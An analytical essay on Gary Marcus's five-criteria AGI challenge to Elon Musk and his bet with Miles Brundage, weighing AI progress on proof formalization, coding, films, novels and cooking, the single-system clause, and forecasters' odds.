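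Some errors are too serious for an extra condition to fix. If an AI had tried to formalize Wiles's proof in the summer of 1993, it would have got stuck at the gap, and the most useful thing it could have done was report where the gap was. None of the three tests has a rule for whether that would count as a success. Marcus can hardly have meant that AI must turn a wrong proof into a valid one, but vluzko's 75 per cent applies to all the proofs posted in 2029, including the wrong ones. In the Brundage bet, one faulty paper could prevent a perfect score unless the judges used their discretion to replace it.

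### What does a page cost?

Bai and colleagues' 20 papers total 411 pages. Their system used about 2.2 billion tokens on them, or 5.4 million per page, and wrote about 270 lines of Lean per page. Token use ranged from 1.2 million per page for one paper to 11.5 million for another. If a million tokens cost a dollar on average, a page would cost about $5 and a 20-page paper just over $100. This estimate excludes experts' time, and two experts reviewed every paper.

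A page of proof can take far more work to formalize when the theory it relies on hasn't yet been formalized. Anthropic's formalization of Wiles's 129-page proof contains roughly 100,000 lines per page, though the comparison is loose because the agents followed a later, simplified version. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output. Buzzard had £1 million for his five-year project, and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

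Less ambitious formalizations are already fairly cheap. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to its Claude models to formalize the well-known result that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Arnal and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically cost about a fifth as much as the median model on the theorems that all nine models proved.

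The Brundage bet allows roughly $1 million of computing per task, or about $50,000 for each of the 20 papers, so the outcome is unlikely to depend on cost.

### Has AI met the criterion?

AI has clearly met Marcus's criterion, as originally worded, on a lenient reading, because it has translated whole papers faithfully. It hasn't met the criterion on a strict reading, which covers every published proof. Even in a well-prepared field, it mistranslated something in a third of the papers, and some published proofs are wrong, so nobody could turn all of them into valid formal proofs.

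The ordinary reading compares AI with specialists who have enough time. In areas that Mathlib covers well, AI is probably about as good as they are and far faster. Its mistakes in stating theorems don't look obviously worse than theirs, given that Browning and colleagues had errors in 11 of 50 statements after careful review. In areas that Mathlib covers poorly, specialists would have to spend years building the theory. The Fermat project suggests that AI could do this sooner, but nobody has shown it for ordinary papers in those areas. The criterion requires AI to handle "arbitrary" proofs, which include the ones in those papers, so AI has not yet met it on this reading either.

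AI would probably fail Manifold's version if it applied to this year's papers, mainly because of the missing theory. With three more years to fill the gaps, AI looks likely to pass. Traders on Manifold put the chance at 83 per cent, which seems about right.

Nobody has yet run the Brundage version. If AI gets each paper entirely right 65 per cent of the time, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment, its chance of getting 20 in a row right is about one in 5,500. But their experts corrected all the mistakes they found, and the bet allows about ten person-weeks of work, or half a week per paper. If the judges let people spend that time correcting the AI's statements, AI could well pass by the end of 2027. If it has to get every statement right alone, it will need to become much more reliable.

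## Could one system pass three of the five, and would that be general intelligence?

One company could build software that only translates proofs, and another could build a robot that only cooks. If both succeeded, AI would have met two of Marcus's criteria, though most people wouldn't call either system general. In June 2024 Marcus ruled out winning this way by adding to his letter that Musk would have to meet three criteria "with a single system".

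### Did the single-system clause change the terms?

Marcus called the addition a clarification, and he has good grounds for that in the original letter. He had said that one or two passes were too few to show that AI was general, and three specialised programs would not show it either. It is hard to see why he would have asked for three passes instead of one if separate systems had counted. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects definitions of AGI, summarises his 2022 proposal as a test for a single system and treats that condition as part of the original.

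The 2022 wording supports the opposite view. Each prediction begins "In 2029, AI will not be able to", which most naturally refers to the whole field, and Musk would win if he "or anyone else" beat three of them. A bettor could reasonably have expected to win with a film program from one laboratory, a novel reader from another and a coding tool from a third. Marcus also made the change after two years of rapid progress, when some models could already take in a whole novel. The change could only help his side.

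Marcus probably meant a single system from the start, but he didn't write that down. If Musk had accepted in 2022, he would have been entitled to the original terms. He never did, so Marcus was free to amend the offer, and the change mainly affected people who had been forecasting on the older wording.

The clause also matters less now than in 2022, when an AI that could formalize proofs would almost certainly have been a specialised program. By 2026 general-purpose models were writing long programs, proving theorems in Lean and answering questions about novels. One, GPT-6 Astra, directed a robot around a kitchen.

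### What counts as one system?

A single system could mean one neural network working alone, one network that uses different tools for different jobs, or a product that passes each request to whichever of several networks suits it.

The narrowest of these would disqualify nearly every agent that has written a long program or a formal proof, because they all run compilers or proof checkers. It would also be an odd standard for a machine, since human programmers use compilers too.

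The widest reading of "one system" would make the clause pointless, because anyone could put a film model, a proof model and a robot's controller behind one chat window and add a few lines of code to forward each request. But banning every product that contains more than one network would be too strict. GPT-5 has an "Auto" mode that switches between a quick model and one that reasons for longer. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, reports a single score for GPT-5 tested in that mode.

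The software around a network can also change its score a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test made of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with software that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Both are general ways of managing memory, so it would be strange to count Astra as a different system with each one.

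It seems better to ask who adapts the system to each task. The forecasting question *When will the first general AI system be devised* excludes any system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks" on its list. Marcus made a similar distinction in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, where he praised a research system that planned far more efficiently than a language model but added that it was purpose-built. He wanted a general-purpose system that could work out for itself what each situation required.

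By that standard, a model that chooses to open Lean for a proof and a compiler for a program counts as one system, but a model that engineers retrain before each task does not. This would exclude Physical Intelligence's model, which the company trained separately for each of Holson's challenges. A specialised prover such as Gauss could contribute only one of the three passes. Marcus's terms with Brundage are a little looser, ruling out ten completely separate systems but allowing some tailoring.

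A judge could enforce this fairly easily by fixing one version of the system in advance, sending it the tasks in random order and keeping its engineers out of the room.

### Which three?

There are ten ways to choose three criteria from five. If no robot can cook in an arbitrary kitchen by the deadline, only four of the ten remain, and AI can afford to fail just one of the other tasks:

| Passes | Fails, besides cooking |
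|---|---|
| Film, novel, code | Proofs |
| Film, novel, proofs | Code |
| Film, code, proofs | Novel |
| Novel, code, proofs | Film |

If AI passes the film and novel tests, passing either the coding or the proof test will be enough for Musk to win. If it fails the film test as well as the cooking test, it has to pass the other three.

With cooking out of reach, Marcus needs only two more failures to win. The outcome could therefore depend on how strictly the judge reads the coding and proof criteria. If the judge insisted on "bug-free" code and took "arbitrary" proofs to mean every proof, AI would fail both, however well it understood films and novels.

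If a robot could cook, AI could win the bet with the film, novel and cooking tasks, the three that ordinary adults can do. To most people, that would look more like general intelligence than passing the novel, code and proof tasks, although either set would win the bet.

### From three passes to AGI

Marcus agreed in advance to pay if AI met three criteria, but he did not claim in his letter that three would prove AGI had arrived. To get from three passes to AGI, someone would need an argument like this:

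1. One system has met three of the five criteria.
2. The three tasks are so different that no narrow skill could account for them all.
3. A system that can do such different things can also do most other things that people can do, including things nobody has tested.
4. It does them about as resourcefully and reliably as a person, which is how Marcus defines AGI.

The bet would establish only the first of these.

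Whether the tasks are different enough depends on which three AI passes. Novels, code and proofs all require a model to read a long text and write another. Code and proofs are closer still, because Lean is a programming language and both tasks let an agent retry until its work passes a checker. Films add pictures and sound, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got most of its score on full-length films from subtitles. Only cooking is clearly a different kind of task.

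If one network can handle films, novels, code and proofs, the tasks may well share an underlying skill, but that skill would be very broad. Marcus expected in 2022 that AI would need many techniques to cover such different abilities, so he can't easily dismiss a system for doing them all with one.

But the list has gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues use a theory that psychologists built from a century of test results to divide human cognition into ten abilities, each of which counts for 10 per cent of an "AGI score". GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and retain what it learns.

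None of Marcus's tasks requires much of that ability. A film or a novel fits in a context window, and a coding agent can keep notes in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They think a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero on memory would still be seriously impaired. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models would probably score higher, but a system could still pass four of the five tasks and remember nothing about them the next day.

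### Would it succeed at tasks nobody has tested?

The weakest step in the argument is inferring from success on the listed tasks that a system can do everything else. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that a collection of narrow abilities isn't obviously the same as general intelligence, and that no list of abilities is complete. Marcus's list has also been public since 2022, so companies have had years to prepare for it.

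A few tests predict many of a person's other abilities because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who follows complicated novels and writes good software can probably plan a holiday. AI's abilities are much more uneven. Astra is among the strongest models at mathematics, but it struggles with all but simple jobs when controlling robot arms.

Astra's results on unfamiliar games are better evidence of flexibility than a pass on any of Marcus's five tasks. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, in games whose rules it had to discover. But the games share a format, so the results are still far from showing that Astra can do most things.

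A better test would pick new tasks at random from a long list of ordinary jobs, once developers could no longer change the system. Its success rate would be a fair estimate of the share of jobs on the list it could do. Three passes on tasks announced seven years earlier can't provide such an estimate.

### A body, and things most people can't do

Another objection is that the cooking test might be unfair to the machine. Cooking depends on hands as well as intelligence, so an intelligent system could fail because its finger motors overheat. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, left physical skills out of their 2025 definition of AGI for this reason, since they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A system could therefore meet that definition without cooking anything.

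But controlling hands is partly a mental skill. To check whether the hardware is to blame, a person could operate the same robot by remote control in the same kitchen. If the person can make dinner with it and the AI can't, the problem is the AI. Marcus's rule also reduces the effect of bad hardware, because an AI can fail at cooking and still win.

The other complaint is that many people couldn't write a 10,000-line program, and very few could formalize a research proof. An adult who understands films and novels but can't cook would meet only two of the criteria, and nobody would say they lacked general intelligence. But Marcus didn't require AI to do all five tasks, so it doesn't have to be an expert in everything.

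A person's failure on one of the criteria is weaker evidence against general intelligence than a machine's, because most people who can't cook could learn in a few months and would remember what they had learned. This ability to learn and retain new skills is a large part of what makes human intelligence general. Marcus's test doesn't measure it, because the test covers only what a system can do in 2029, not how it learned to do it.

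### Do the experts agree with Marcus's test?

Shane Legg told Marcus he was happy with the definition of AGI, but he was not endorsing the three-out-of-five rule. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that Ben Goertzel thought passing the tests would signify real progress, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would signify AGI. Neither man's support therefore shows that a system passing three of the five would be AGI.

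Legg later co-wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates systems by how well they perform and how broad their abilities are, rather than against a fixed list. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this framework recognises only "narrow" and "general" systems, and they propose five grades of generality. Only a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks gets the top grade. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes measuring a system's cognitive abilities.

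If generality comes in degrees, a system that passed three of the five criteria would fall somewhere in the middle, and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. In an article discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues agree that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence, but they argue that today's AI already has it by reasonable standards. On their view, AI would have reached general intelligence before passing Marcus's test.

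If a single system met three of the five criteria, that would be strong evidence that AI had become broadly useful for intellectual work. But it would be fairly weak evidence of AGI by Marcus's own definition, mainly because it would show little about how the system handles new kinds of tasks.

### Would success prove Marcus wrong about deep learning?

In his letter, Marcus predicted that AI would fail and said that deep learning needed help from other techniques. A system that passed three of the five criteria would prove the first claim wrong, but the second might still be right, because the best coding and proof agents don't rely on a neural network alone.

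The help Marcus has wanted for decades is symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, such as "if the account is overdrawn, refuse the payment". A system that combines such rules with a neural network is called neurosymbolic. In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus claimed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code is neurosymbolic.

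He pointed to a 3,167-line component at the centre of the program, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Anthropic wrote it this way, he argued, because a language model is too erratic to trust when a pattern has to be exactly right. He thought AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky would have recognised the approach at once. He also counted running any ordinary code as symbolic AI, a definition that would include compilers and proof checkers. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic.

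On X, Marcus called Claude Code the biggest advance since GPT-4 but "still not AGI". He has also denied that he considers AI labs' use of such tools a failure, so he could hardly refuse to pay Musk because the winning system had used a compiler.

A reader replied under Marcus's post that generative AI has had symbolic software around it almost from the start. OpenAI, for example, checked GPT-3's output for objectionable content by simple text matching. Others complained that by this standard even the password check on ChatGPT would make it neurosymbolic. Every large program contains if-then rules, so their presence in Claude Code doesn't show that they make it good at programming.

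To find out which part of a system produces a result, one has to change that part and keep the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol proved far more theorems when it could run Lean and correct its mistakes than when it had one attempt and no tools. This supports Marcus, though part of the gain came from being allowed to try again. Changing the network matters too, since Epoch AI thinks the best models of a year earlier would have solved only a little over half as many MirrorCode tasks as Claude Opus 4.7.

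His critics can also argue that the rule-following tools existed before networks were good enough to use them. Compilers date from the 1950s and Lean from 2013, but in 2022 nobody could get a reliable 10,000-line program by connecting GPT-3 to a compiler. The networks have since improved, largely through more training and computing power. On this account, deep learning did most of what Marcus doubted it could do, with help from tools that people also use.

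Astra makes the argument harder to settle. On the ARC games, it expressed the rules it discovered as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track them. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus as finding it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. An opponent could argue the reverse, because Astra produced these symbols itself, as one would expect if a neural network can learn to reason without a separate symbolic component.

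Scott Alexander made a related argument in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He suggested that people don't have a dedicated world-modelling faculty either, only messy patterns of thought that come close to one when they work well. If he is right, AI systems may not need such a faculty added.

If engineers' rules, compilers and a network's own notes all count as symbolic AI, it is hard to think of a useful system that could prove Marcus's diagnosis wrong. His timing is easier to test, because in 2022 he doubted that seven years would be enough. If a neurosymbolic system passes three of the five criteria by 2029, he will have been right about the methods needed but wrong about how long it would take to combine them.

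### What do forecasters expect?

The table gives forecasts for the criteria from Metaculus and Manifold, all of which run to the end of 2029.

| Question | Site and date | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | 99% |
| Novel | Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | 99% (402 forecasters) |
| Cooking | Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | 26% (308 forecasters) |
| Code | Manifold, 9 May 2026 | 80% |
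| Proofs | Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | 90% |
| Proofs | Metaculus, 17 November 2025 | 85% (127 forecasters) |
| Proofs | Manifold, September 2024 | 70% (88 traders) |
| Proofs | Manifold, 9 May 2026 | 83% (98 traders) |
| More than two of the five | Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | 96% |

Forecasters disagree most about cooking. The range shown beside the 26 per cent for Barnett's question ran from 12 to 54 per cent. They also disagree about proofs more than the 85 per cent in Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* suggests. That figure is a median, and the mean was only 74.8 per cent, so a minority must have been much more doubtful. Some of them may have taken "arbitrary" literally. Manifold traders, who can go by vluzko's threshold of 75 per cent, became more confident over the same period.

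The 96 per cent for more than two criteria almost certainly includes cases where different systems meet different criteria, since the question's wording doesn't require a single system. The size of the number also fits that reading. If the five outcomes were independent, the December 2024 chances from Metaculus and Manifold's 80 per cent for code would give AI about a 98 per cent chance of meeting at least three criteria. Setting the chance of a robot cook to zero would lower this by less than one point. Failures would probably be correlated, since a judge who was strict about code would be strict about proofs too, and that could easily explain the difference between 98 and 96. A forecast that required a single system would also have to subtract the chance that three criteria were met only by different systems, and 96 per cent leaves almost no room for that.

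Requiring one system to pass all three should lower the estimate, but probably not by much, since general-purpose models already come close to the best results on several of the tasks. A strict judge is a bigger risk to Musk's side.

Forecasters don't seem to treat passing three criteria as equivalent to AGI. In September 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of AGI before 2029 at 42 per cent, less than half the forecast chance of AI meeting more than two of Marcus's criteria. The AGI question's deadline was a year earlier, though, and the two sites attract different people. Manifold traders also gave a 19 per cent chance that Marcus would say before 2030 that AGI had been achieved.

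## How does the bet with Miles Brundage differ, and how does it stand?

Unlike the 2022 offer, Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage was accepted, and the two men agreed on rules for deciding who wins. Brundage had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, most recently as its senior adviser on AGI readiness. He expected AI to improve much faster than Marcus did. They published their terms on 30 December 2024.

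### The terms

Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If AI can do seven or fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

The two men have to agree on the judges, who can consult anyone they like and take months to decide, so the result may not come until well into 2028. Marcus explains in the announcement that the judges should ask whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which he and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if no system has tackled it, perhaps because there is no money in it. The judges would then estimate whether somebody could have done it. This rule helps Brundage, and the 2022 offer has no similar rule.

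The bet lets engineers tailor a system to a task because, according to the announcement, nobody expects a person to write an Oscar-quality screenplay without having seen a film. The judges can also give an opinion on how general the successful systems are. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" part of AGI, a stronger claim than Marcus made about three successes in 2022.

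### What the odds show about each man

Brundage stands to gain $2,000 or lose $20,000. At these 10 to 1 odds, he comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is more than 20,000/22,000, or about 91 per cent, while Marcus needs a chance of just over 9 per cent.

Marcus added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's own beliefs from them. He is right, because someone who thought he had a one-in-five chance of beating Brundage would accept these odds, as would someone who was 99 per cent sure of winning.

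The odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they seem, because both men pledged to donate their own sums whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the winner picks the charity for the whole $22,000. Compared with each man choosing where his own money goes, Brundage can gain control of $2,000 or lose control of $20,000. He therefore still needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even, but losing would be much less bad for him than losing $20,000 outright. If he thought a dollar did 80 per cent as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, losing would be about as bad for him as wasting $4,000. Someone might accept that risk for a public test of his views even if he was less than 91 per cent sure of winning, and the two men do describe the bet as a contribution to public discussion.

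### Four old tasks and six new ones

The film, novel, code and proof tasks all appear in the 2022 offer. According to the announcement, the list comes from proposals Marcus made in 2023 and 2024, but the coding task is almost word for word the one he offered Musk. The two men left out cooking because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and because the hardware was unpredictable. The omission helps Brundage, since cooking is the criterion from the 2022 list that AI is furthest from meeting.

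The other six tasks depend much more on somebody's opinion of quality:

| New task | What judges can check | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Brief biographies and obituaries, with no obvious inventions | Whether reliable sources support each fact | Whether the piece is engaging and well written |
| Learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solving original puzzles in it | Levels completed, time taken | Which games make a fair test |
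| Legal briefs with no invented cases | Whether each case exists | Whether the argument is cogent and persuasive |
| Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The facts in the non-fiction | Nearly everything else |
| Oscar-calibre screenplays | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Whether the result is correct and new | How much it changes the field |

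AI has to do the last three with little or no human involvement.

According to the announcement, four of the ten tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". If the list follows that order, the tasks for ordinary adults include writing obituaries, which a later amendment says must match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality, a standard few ordinary adults could meet. The most difficult group would include both translating proofs and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, although AI is much closer to the first than to the second.

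### Why Brundage needs at least one prize-level success

Marcus's 2022 offer allows AI to fail two of five tasks, while his bet with Brundage allows it to fail two of ten. Three of those ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Brundage needs eight successes, so he can't win unless AI achieves at least one of these three, plus one more for each of the other seven tasks it fails.

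The table shows how this affects his chances if the ten results are independent.

| Chance on each of the seven other tasks | Chance on each prize-level task | Brundage's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 91% |
| 90% | 55% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |
| 90% | 10% | 14% |

To break even, Brundage would need better than even chances on each of the prize-level tasks, even if the other seven were certain. The results won't be fully independent. A system that can write a great novel can probably write a great screenplay, so the prize-level tasks may well succeed or fail together, which makes him less likely to win through exactly one of them. But the other seven tasks may also succeed together, which would help him.

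Several readers complained that these three tasks go well beyond AGI, since hardly any people can do them, and one told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal. The complaint is fair if the list is meant to define general intelligence, but Brundage agreed to the tasks, and he predicted that AI would soon be better than people at most things.

### Obituaries and legal briefs

Suppose an obituary contains sixty facts and an AI gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 55 per cent of its obituaries will be free of mistakes. With 99.9 per cent accuracy on each fact, 94 per cent will be. The bet rules out only "obvious" inventions, so a wrong middle name might not matter, but an invented marriage would.

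The language models of 2024 would probably have failed the obituary task. In a study by Kim and colleagues, readers found at least one faulty claim in nearly every model-written summary of a new novel that they checked. Those models worked from a single text, whereas an obituary writer has to reconcile several sources. But the bet doesn't forbid the use of sources, so an agent can look up every fact before it finishes.

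Legal briefs are easier to check. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Software can catch such cases by searching a legal database for every citation, then make the model replace any that are missing. One of Marcus and Brundage's readers used ChatGPT several times a day and was still shocked by how often it made things up. The reader thought biographies and briefs might be possible with a program that corrected the model before the user saw its answer. Coding and proof agents already work much like this, using compilers and Lean to catch errors.

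A search can confirm that a cited case exists, but a person has to read the case to notice that it doesn't support the argument. Similarly, Lean can accept a formal proof that proves the wrong theorem. The bet mentions only invented cases, but a brief that misdescribes real ones would hardly be cogent.

Another reader objected that the terms don't say how often AI has to succeed, so one lucky brief might count. But the judges have enough discretion to ask for twenty. If an AI invented a case in one brief out of five, a single brief would be clean 80 per cent of the time, but twenty in a row would be clean only about 1 per cent of the time.

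AI looks capable of doing these two tasks by the end of 2027, and the best systems of 2026 may already be able to. This estimate is based mainly on how well agents do other work that software can check. A direct test would give the same material to an AI and to working obituary writers or lawyers, then ask editors or retired judges to rate the results without knowing who wrote them.

### New video games

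The best evidence on this task is ARC-AGI-3, the collection of small games in which GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on how much the software around it let it remember. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, because all of them can use the same software. But Marcus and Brundage asked what is feasible and allowed some tailoring, so the higher score matters more for their bet.

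A score of 99.9 per cent would easily satisfy the part of the task about original puzzles if the judges accepted these games as typical, but they probably shouldn't. The ARC games are turn-based and played on a small grid of coloured squares, whereas "almost any new video game" includes games that involve steering a car or dodging bullets. When Astra directed a robot in a kitchen, the robot had to stand still while the model was processing, and a player who paused like that would lose most action games. Commercial games also have three-dimensional worlds, and many take dozens of hours to finish, although the bet requires only the basics.

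The judges could test this quite cheaply by buying twenty games in the week of their release, including some fast ones, and comparing an AI's progress after three hours with that of first-time players. Astra would probably do well at the puzzle and strategy games. It is much less certain that Astra or a successor could keep up in the fast ones, and "almost" allows only a few failures.

### Books and screenplays

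The bet requires AI to write something of Pulitzer or Oscar calibre, not to win either prize, and there is no objective way to measure that calibre. Even the people who award the prizes can't always agree. In 2012 the Pulitzer board gave no prize for fiction because none of the three finalists won a majority of its votes.

One reader suggested a blind test to Marcus and Brundage. Judges would read AI-written books mixed with prize-winning ones they hadn't read, and AI would pass if the judges grouped one of its books with the winners. This is better than asking people whether they admire a book they know a machine wrote. But the test would have to use whole books, because a model can imitate a fine style for a few pages without being able to sustain a story. It could also be difficult to find judges who are well read but haven't read the prize-winners.

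Some bettors avoid the problem by naming one person to decide the outcome. *2025 in AI predictions* describes a $1,000 bet between Michael Druggan and another X user on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by the end of 2030. The mathematician Daniel Litt will decide who wins. A panel with broad discretion is a similar solution, and should depend less on one person's taste.

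In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks predictions about AI's abilities with help from two AI models, Sol and Fable. One of the harder predictions is that AI will turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play, as good as the much-admired *Counterfeit Monkey*. Both models judged this "pretty clearly not met yet", but thought AI had probably met an easier version, pointing to games on sale that were advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that people had done more of the work on those games than the advertising implied, but thought a good agent could probably make one without human help. An excellent text adventure is a lower bar than a Pulitzer-calibre novel, so AI's apparent failure to reach it is evidence against Brundage, though it is based on one person's taste and the opinions of two AI models.

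The $1 million budget would pay for more than 7,000 novels, even if the AI spent a hundred times as much on rewriting each one as on drafting it. If a million tokens of output cost $10, a 100,000-word draft costs about $1.30. But someone has to find the best novel. Ten person-weeks, or about fifty working days, is enough to read perhaps fifty novels, and the bet allows little or no human involvement anyway. The AI would therefore have to recognise a great novel among thousands of competent ones. Compilers and Lean can reject faulty code and proofs, but nothing comparable exists for novels.

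The book task also requires both fiction and non-fiction. Prize-winning non-fiction often depends on years of interviews and archival research, which would be hard for an AI to do without human help. Screenplays are much shorter and don't need that kind of research, so they may be Brundage's best chance among the three. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the screenwriter Paul Schrader said in 2025 that the first AI feature film was only two years away, but such a film could still have a script written by a person, and a script written by AI might not be good.

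### A Nobel-calibre discovery

Success is easier to test in science than in literature, because other scientists can check whether a result is true. Judging a result's importance is harder and usually takes longer. In 1964 Peter Higgs proposed the particle that now bears his name, and he received his Nobel Prize in 2013. The panel would have to decide within months whether a discovery made in 2027 was of Nobel calibre.

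The bet requires AI to make a prize-winning discovery with hardly any human help. A reader proposed that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might qualify. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But people chose the problem and designed and trained the program, so AlphaFold is an example of people making a prize-winning discovery about how to use AI.

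OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts are closer to that, since an AI wrote them and computers have checked many of the proofs. However, "paradigm-shifting" normally means changing how a field thinks, which is different from solving a problem that mathematicians have already posed. Mathematics also has no Nobel Prize, although the judges could decide that a great theorem was of the same calibre. In physics, chemistry or medicine, someone would usually have to run experiments, and the judges would need to decide whether a technician following the AI's instructions counted as human involvement.

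The AI companies disagreed in 2025 about how soon this might happen. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes OpenAI as expecting AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, which would be too late for Brundage. Anthropic expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Hassabis wanted AI to come up with something like relativity from the information Einstein had, and thought that was probably three to five years away. OpenAI's forecast now looks too cautious for mathematics, where an AI can check its own proofs, but it may be about right for sciences that depend on slow experiments.

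### Marcus's forecast for the end of 2025

Just after the bet, Marcus forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He listed this among his high-confidence predictions and added that he wouldn't be shocked if AI reliably solved none of the tasks.

A year later Marcus judged that he had been right, and that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)" of the tasks. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true. The LessWrong review *2025 in AI predictions* also marked the forecast correct, and listed reading as the one task AI could perhaps do. Traders on Manifold had been less sure in September 2025, when they still gave a 28 per cent chance that some AI would solve more than four that year.

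The success of Marcus's forecast is only weak evidence about who will win the bet. The forecast required one system to do all the tasks, while the bet allows different systems to do different tasks. Most of the best results on code and proofs also came in 2026, after the forecast expired.

Brundage didn't become noticeably more cautious after making the bet. The same review quotes his 2025 prediction of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". He could be right and still lose the bet, because an AI that was superhuman in most respects might write only decent novels. The reviewer also thought Brundage was probably wrong to predict that AI able to cause a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would arrive in 2025.

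### Who is ahead?

Forecasters have favoured Marcus from the start. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him an 83 per cent chance in early January 2025 and Brundage 17 per cent. By mid-November, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* listed Marcus at 85.5 per cent and Brundage at 14.5. At those chances, Brundage would lose about $16,800 on average in an ordinary bet on the same terms. His 14.5 per cent is close to the 14 per cent he would have if AI had a 90 per cent chance on each of the seven other tasks and 10 per cent on each prize-level one.

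Both forecasts predate Astra and the progress of 2026, so Brundage's chances are probably somewhat better now. But he has less than 15 months left, and AI is far from certain to succeed at all seven other tasks. Nobody has shown that AI follows films as well as people do, and the proof task requires 20 successes out of 20. An estimate much above one in four would be hard to justify without better evidence that AI can do prize-level work. Forecasters on Metaculus don't generally expect AGI by the bet's deadline either. In a 2026 snapshot, their median estimate for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range beginning in March 2028.

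Neither man appears to have commented publicly on the bet itself in 2026. In his predictions for that year, Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which suggests he still expects to win. He also disputed Musk's claim in August that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. All ten tasks are digital and the bet has the same deadline, so Brundage should win easily if Musk is right.

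By late September, Marcus's main public concern was safety. In a PBS News interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he argued that AI companies can't be left to police themselves. He and Brundage are closer on safety than on the speed of progress. When they announced their bet, Brundage doubted that very rapid progress was ideal and wanted there to be "brakes". Marcus worried about what would happen if AI advanced quickly without major progress on aligning it with human values.
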